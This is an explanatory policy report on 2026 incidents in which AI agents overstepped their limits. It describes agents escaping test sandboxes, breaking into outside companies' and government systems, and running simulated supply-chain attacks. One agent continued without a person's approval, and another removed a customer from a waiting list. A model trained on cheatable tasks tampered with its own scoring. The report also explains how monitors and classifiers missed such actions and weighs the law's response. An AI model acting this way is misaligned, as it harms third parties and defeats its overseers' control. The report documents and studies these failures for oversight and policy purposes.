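The activity ran from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. The team stopped the tests within about an hour. It has since tightened internet access and begun adding live monitoring. It also now checks that each task has a permitted solution, because errors in some prompts had led agents to conclude that none existed.

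AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The restriction stayed the same, but the agents became able to do more with the access it allowed.

### Two cases with ordinary tasks

All those agents had instructions to hack something, so it is less surprising that they did. The agent in the Medicare case, however, was looking for public statistics when it entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. Mint reports that OpenAI has since added stronger isolation, tighter internet limits and more monitoring for similar evaluations, but doesn't report which safeguards were on at the time. The Australian government also issued a mandatory direction to its own agencies in response.

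In the other Australian case, an ordinary user wanted to book a gym class. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the user's assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The article gives no details of the assistant's safeguards. In response, Australia's cyber security agency repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person approve their actions.

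Most people would have considered booking a gym class low-risk. The user could judge their own risk of missing a class, but couldn't know that the gym's system would let an assistant alter other people's bookings. The harm was tiny, but the same thing could happen with a clinic's waiting list.

### Which limits would have worked

The table compares four kinds of restriction across these cases. "Reported" means the organisation involved tested the restriction afterwards, stated its effect or saw it work. "Inferred" means the entry is this report's judgement, based on the published facts.

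| Case | Narrower permissions | Limits in the system's design | Automated check | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Inferred: partly, as the agents already lacked direct internet access | Inferred: possibly, if the sandboxes had shared no service | Reported: OpenAI's reviewer would have flagged many of the actions | Inferred: unlikely with about 1,200 agents |
| Anthropic's three main cases | Reported: yes, if the connection had been closed as intended | Inferred: yes, with a second block outside the test environment | Reported: hacking classifiers would have blocked all three, auto mode two | Inferred: perhaps, but an approver might also have believed the targets were fictional |
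| AISI's runs | Inferred: mostly, if agents could download but not post or send | Inferred: yes, if separate software enforced that rule | Inferred: probably, for the most serious actions | Reported: an outside maintainer refused the malicious code |
| Medicare portal | Inferred: yes, with access only to public pages | Inferred: yes, if the service had refused the agent | Inferred: uncertain | Inferred: perhaps, if the request showed that the page wasn't public |
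| Gym booking | Inferred: little, as the task required changing a booking | Inferred: yes, if the booking system had enforced its own rules | Inferred: perhaps, as removing a customer went beyond the request | Inferred: yes, if the user saw that someone else would lose a place |

In the last two rows, the most reliable limit is the one built into the website rather than the agent. The gym's members could presumably always have broken its rules, but few had the skill or patience to find out how. Restricting one agent does not protect a site from the next agent, which may have no restrictions.

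The reported results on automated checks need some caution because the developers knew what to look for when they ran them. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI also used the incident to improve its monitoring. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. This finding supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, though auto mode would still have missed one case in three.

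### Two readings of the incidents

One reading of the incident is that a capable agent will find a gap in any boundary. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before relying on it, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. When OpenAI repaired the damage, the agents found another way out within a day. In a personal view published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses, and thought it might be the last.

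The other reading is that the testers had given the models a way out. Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" in a test with the safety filters turned off. Anthropic's models needed no skill to leave their test environment, and AISI's had permission to use the internet. The models also ran without protections that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

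The second reading fits most of the cases better. Only the Hugging Face incident clearly shows agents breaking through a barrier that was working as intended. The phrase "any boundary" is also too broad. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests of unreleased models and found agents exploiting various mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, but none that had broken through to outside systems they weren't supposed to reach.

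The second reading still gives reason for concern, because people will go on making such mistakes. An open connection did no harm when the model could barely use it. With a more capable agent, the same mistake leads to a break-in, so the people who set up the agent's restrictions have to make fewer mistakes to keep the risk the same.

Even rare failures also become likely over enough runs. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, if runs were independent, another 100,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one more such run. Many of the original runs presumably had no open connection, so the rate among those that did must have been higher. Likewise, if one unprotected run in ten would attack infrastructure, reducing that rate a hundredfold would still leave about ten attacks in 10,000 runs.

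### Whether newer models behave better

Developers hope that training will make agents less willing to overstep as they become more capable of it. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case to compare its models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do on the real internet.

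The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off.

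Both results could be right. OpenAI tested everyday work, in which a well-behaved agent has few reasons to attack anyone, while AISI tested agents that had a hacking task and fewer protections. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as willingness. If an older model attempts an attack in 20% of runs and succeeds in a third of those attempts, its rate is about 7%. A newer model that attempts one in only 15% of runs but always succeeds would have a rate of 15%, making it more dangerous even though it attempts attacks less often.

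Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, that in outside evaluations Astra sometimes asked for permission, received no answer from a person, and continued anyway. An approval rule that relies on the agent to wait would have failed in those runs, while software that holds the action until a person responds would have prevented the agent from continuing.

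Both companies trace part of the problem to training that rewards cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system became more common during one of the training runs that produced its research model, and that the training then reinforced them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, so better training tasks should help. But Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and when it stopped to check, it found problems in more than 10%.

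### What the incident counts measure

Nobody can yet tell from incident databases whether restrictions are failing more often. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, break-ins, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. METR's 44 incidents, by contrast, all involve agents acting against their users' intentions. A case in which an agent stole data at its user's request could belong in the Vienna database but not in METR's.

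How incidents are counted matters even more. AISI's tests could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, more than either database's total. Counting each upload separately would make it appear that there was a crisis in image handling.

Entries can also become outdated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a partly AI-generated entry in a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards. It dates the breaches to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured tests. Anthropic has since disclosed the January case and put more of the blame on its models.

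None of these counts includes the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so they can't give a failure rate. They also depend on whether developers search for incidents, since a developer that never searches will report none. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, which eventually covered about 481 million records.

### Pauses and new controls

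Nolan (2026) reports that after the summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Anthropic also suspended hacking tests of its unreleased models, including those run by outside testers. It restarted its own tests with a classifier that can block an escape attempt before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It resumed the outside tests under new rules, asking testers to keep the internet off by default, confirm that each task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, when it would be false to tell the model "you do not have internet access."

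OpenAI now monitors its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests, and Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they use tools at all. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also requires safeguards for models with critical hacking ability to protect against unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as against malicious users. Other firms also reacted, including US banks that narrowed their own agents' access.

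These changes didn't end the problem. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By the end of November, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra.

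The September escape supports the first reading more strongly than most of the summer's cases because it came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. It was also much smaller than the July attack, and OpenAI stopped it before announcing it. An agent that briefly contacts a chatbot does far less damage than hundreds that roam another company's servers for days. For the most capable agents, noticing and stopping a breach quickly may matter as much as having a strong barrier.

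## Whether the limits should be law or left to developers and users

An OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only in mid-September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Until then, the company alone decided how tightly to restrict the agent, whether the restrictions had failed and whom to tell. Governments could take over some of these decisions with binding rules that apply before release. Companies could instead keep the decisions but follow voluntary standards, or courts could hold someone liable after an agent does harm. A country can use all three approaches, but a legislature decides how strict the limits must be under binding rules, the industry decides under voluntary standards, and a judge decides in liability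 cases.

### What the EU's oversight duty would require

Binding rules can protect people who never agreed to the risk. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no contract with the assistant's maker and no say in how the assistant was set up. Rules also apply to every competitor, so a firm loses less by being careful.

The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. Suppose the office manager's firm builds an agent that reads 400 job applications, ranks them and emails the rejections. The agent's provider would have to design it so that the person overseeing it can:

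- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for signs that something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the agent
- stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign human oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. A firm that creates and uses its own agent to sift CVs would probably be both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives creating such an agent as an example of how an organisation takes on a provider's duties.

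Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each step. Its one fixed approval rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

For the recruitment agent, the power to override would probably be the most restrictive requirement. A rejection email is hard to take back, so the firm would have to hold the emails until the overseer had looked at the ranking. At three minutes per application, she would need 20 hours, and the firm built the agent to avoid that work. She would presumably check a sample, but the Act doesn't specify how large a sample.

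### A law about purposes

The Act classifies many systems by purpose, but a general-purpose agent has no single purpose. The invoice assistant could empty the firm's bank account, yet paying suppliers isn't on the Annex III list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply. If the manager asked it to rank the job applications in the same mailbox, it would be doing high-risk work with the same model, tools and permissions. The list covers uses that can seriously affect people's lives, but it mostly leaves out what an agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions.

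The European Commission's draft guidelines close some loopholes. A provider can't avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. Linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read the applications and another rank them. Adding human oversight doesn't change whether a system is high-risk either, because the draft treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm.

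Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk class if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Hogan Lovells says human involvement can count towards this exemption but isn't enough by itself. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so an agent that ranks job applicants almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

A harder case arises when a customer starts using an agent for recruitment, a purpose its maker never mentioned. The EU AI Act can then treat the customer as the provider, with design duties for a model it didn't build. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, addresses part of this problem. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the law specifies the information, technical access and help that the original provider must give. But as of 20 November 2026 the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines,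 which won't bind the courts.

### The delay, and who enforces the rules

The oversight duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

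A high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Some agents could therefore remain exempt for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, and regulators will have to decide when this counts as a significant change.

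The main weakness of binding rules is that they change slowly. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. By mid-August, new sessions on most plans started in auto mode. A law written around the February product would have been out of date within six months.

Enforcement also requires staff. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU was about to gain powers to demand access to the most advanced models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. These powers cover the models that agents run on, even though the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

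Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which customers can't do. But an audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies, and a company could faithfully follow weak procedures.

A regulator can also apply existing duties to agents without creating a category for them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must understand how much autonomy a system has and how to control it under stress. The regulator also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent. A bank that refused such payments would stop the invoice assistant from paying anyone, even though the assistant's maker and user had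 not restricted it.

### Voluntary standards and who checks them

Voluntary standards can change as quickly as the products, and their authors can draw on the experience of the engineers who build agents. OpenAI published an early example, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in December 2023, less than nine months after the release of AutoGPT. It divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that builds and runs the agent, and the user. It proposes seven practices:

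1. test whether the agent suits the task
2. limit its actions and require approval for some of them
3. give it cautious default behaviour
4. make its activity understandable to the user
5. monitor it automatically
6. make it traceable to someone responsible
7. keep the ability to shut it down.

The paper outlines most of the restrictions now in use. It also lists unsolved problems with each practice, and argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

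Later efforts come from governments. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme on agent standards the following month. In September, after a summer of incidents, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITWeb reports that Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation".

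| Standard | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's practices | The seven practices above | Each company checks itself |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on agents' access and autonomy, accountable people, approval at important points, technical controls and informed users | Each organisation checks itself |
| NIST's agent work | Industry's help in developing standards for security, identity and communication between agents | NIST has no power to enforce standards |
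| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor, but the accord has no legal force |

The main weakness of leaving limits to developers is the lack of outside checks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* concedes that developers test their agents with their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. The company wants bodies such as NIST to maintain shared benchmarks for how well agents resist prompt injection and how reliably they tell users when they are uncertain. Such benchmarks would make it harder for developers to choose tests that flatter their products, but they wouldn't oblige a developer with a poor score to change anything. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research firm World Wide Worx, compared self-policing to a wolf guarding a henhouse and told ITWeb that only serious consequences such as jail would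 work.

### Who pays for damage to someone else's system

Liability after harm leaves the choice of safeguards to the people who know the system, but makes them pay if they choose badly. It also covers agents and uses that no legislator foresaw. For example, suppose the office manager gives the invoice assistant every permission it requests and tells it to find the missing invoices "whatever it takes". A supplier's website refuses access to one of them. The assistant gets in by exploiting a flaw in the site and deletes order records, which costs the supplier £80,000. The manager is the user, her firm is the deployer, and the company that trained the model and sells the assistant is the developer.

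The supplier can't sue the assistant, so it needs a claim against a person or a company. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) gives the abstract of an article by Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland. He argues that "AI agent" is a technological label, and that these systems can't owe duties or bear responsibility because they have no legal personality.

The most obvious claim is negligence. In common-law countries, the supplier would generally have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Courts often hesitate to compensate purely financial losses, so the supplier might first have to argue that deleted records count as damaged property.

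| Defendant | What the supplier would try to show | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | She should have foreseen that her instruction and permissions could lead the assistant into someone else's system | She asked only for invoices and never authorised a break-in |
| The firm | It is responsible for her carelessness at work, or failed to set sensible limits itself | It used the product as the developer intended |
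| The developer | A safer design was available at a reasonable cost and would have prevented the damage | The firm chose the permissions and ignored the developer's advice |

The manager's broad permission is no defence against the supplier, because she couldn't authorise access to a system that wasn't hers. It mainly affects how blame is divided between the firm and the developer. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig argues that an agent's autonomy begins with what people give it, such as tasks, tools and login details. That favours blaming the firm. But he also says that agents decide how to reach the goal, which favours blaming the developer, who trained the model that made this decision.

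Some US courts have weighed reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that confining the assistant to the firm's own systems would cost £200 a year in unfinished work, and would remove a 1% yearly chance of an £80,000 loss. P × L is then £800, so the firm should have confined it. If the chance were only 0.1%, P × L would be £80 and the firm would not have been careless. Nobody can yet say which probability is closer to the truth.

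### Who accessed the computer

The supplier might also rely on hacking law. The leading US case concerns Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, which has an agent that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, then obtained a court order against the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits some kinds of intentional unauthorised access. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside.

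The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court's decision depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions. The court therefore found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help.

This would make it hard for the supplier to use hacking law against the developer if the assistant ran in the manager's own browser. It could also shift the legal risk to the manager, as the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns. But the law covers intentional access, and the manager didn't intend to enter the supplier's database, so a claim against her might fail too. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that the judges were worried about exposing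 individual users to criminal liability.

The ruling may not extend to agents that run somewhere other than the user's own machine. Meta's Muse, for example, runs on a cloud computer, so it would connect to a website from there. The court limited its decision to the facts before it and sent the case back to the lower court. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* notes that contract and tort claims (torts are civil wrongs such as negligence) remain possible. If the firm had accepted website terms that banned automated access, the supplier could sue it for breaking them without proving carelessness.

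### When nobody can tell whose fault it was

The supplier may find a claim against the developer hardest to prove, because it would have to explain what was wrong with a product whose workings it can't inspect. Even the developer may be unable to explain why a model with hundreds of billions of parameters broke in. An Australian opinion piece, Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026), proposes that when nobody can prove who was at fault, the user and the developer should each be liable for the whole loss and divide the cost between themselves.

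Suppose a court would assign 70% of the supplier's £80,000 loss to the firm and 30% to the developer, and the firm goes bankrupt. If each owed only its share, the supplier would recover £24,000. Under the proposal, it could recover all £80,000 from the developer. The developer would then be paying for its customer's carelessness, and would probably respond by restricting every customer's agent.

The piece presents that result as a good thing. It argues that developers will have to give up abilities such as logging in with passwords and making payments, because an agent will treat any outside limit as an obstacle to get round. The summer's incidents give this some support, but the argument overlooks limits that work whatever the agent is trying to do. For example, a payment service that accepts only registered suppliers will reject a payment to anyone else, regardless of why the assistant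 proposed it.

Liability works poorly when victims don't notice the harm, as happened with the break-ins by Anthropic's models, or don't know who caused it. If victims traced the damage to the right company in only one case in four, a developer would pay an average of £20,000 for each £80,000 of harm, and would have too little reason to prevent it. The harm may also exceed what the company responsible can pay.

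In most of the major incidents in 2026, the agents were working for their own developers or for testers, so the question of how to divide the blame didn't arise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has told developers that their legal responsibility for cyber attacks covers testing as well as products on sale. He has subpoenaed OpenAI, ITWeb reports. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegating to an agent turns into losing control of it.

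### Australia's proposed offence

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. A reporting rule would make liability work better by helping victims find out whom to sue.

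Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents quickly. The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

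As described, the offence would depend on what the company failed to do, so prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone there intended the harm. They would still have to show which steps were reasonable. A court would probably look at what other developers do and what standards bodies recommend, so a voluntary standard could become a legal minimum. In the supplier's case, the offence would apply to the developer but not the firm that granted the permissions.

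The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to be criminally liable because, he says, fines can hardly be large enough to matter to such wealthy companies. Australia has not made them so. The recommendation is only that officials consider options. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and has not published the review's findings. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

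### Whether the law should require approval

Legislators who choose binding rules must decide whether to require approval of particular actions. Anthropic argues against prescribing "specific interaction patterns", such as approval of every action, because they create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The quotations are from the company's February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, as quoted by jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki.

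Its later experiment with paid testers is a good reason not to require approval of every action. Requiring approval by law could also shift the blame to whoever gave it. If the manager had approved 300 harmless steps and then the break-in, the developer could cite her approval in court, even though the product's constant requests had led her to stop reading them.

The main dispute is whether a law should name a few actions that always need a person's approval. Hardly anyone proposes requiring approval for every action. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it for high-stakes actions, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act is already close to what Anthropic asks for.

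Supporters of fixed requirements can point out that it is hard to verify whether a person was "able to intervene". A log shows whether someone approved a payment before it left the account, but whether they could have stopped an agent in time depends on who was watching, how fast the agent worked and how clearly the screen showed the problem. The company selling the agent would often judge whether its customers had enough control, even though it profits when they interrupt the agent less.

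Anthropic also observes that people allow models less freedom than the models can handle. Its opponents can reply that this is no reason to allow more. If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, legislators could limit it for certain actions no matter how capable the model becomes. Auto mode's ban on sending secrets outside is already such a limit.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, would set some limits by law and leave others to users when agents shop for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to get their confirmation if its provider was being paid to propose the deal or had another conflict of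 interest.

This rule requires approval only where the consumer has a particular reason to distrust the recommendation, so an agent without a conflict of interest can still act alone. But a shop's own assistant always has an interest in selling the shop's goods, so it might never be able to buy them without asking. The proposal also doesn't directly address merchants who hide instructions to agents on their product pages, and it leaves 27 national legal systems to decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads its instructions. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

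Fixed requirements are most convincing for actions that are rare, serious and easy for software to recognise, such as changing a supplier's bank details or wiping a live database. The law could require the software to hold these actions until a person decides, but it couldn't make the person read the request. To check whether approvers are reading requests, a regulator could require firms to test them with fake ones and set a minimum share that they must refuse.
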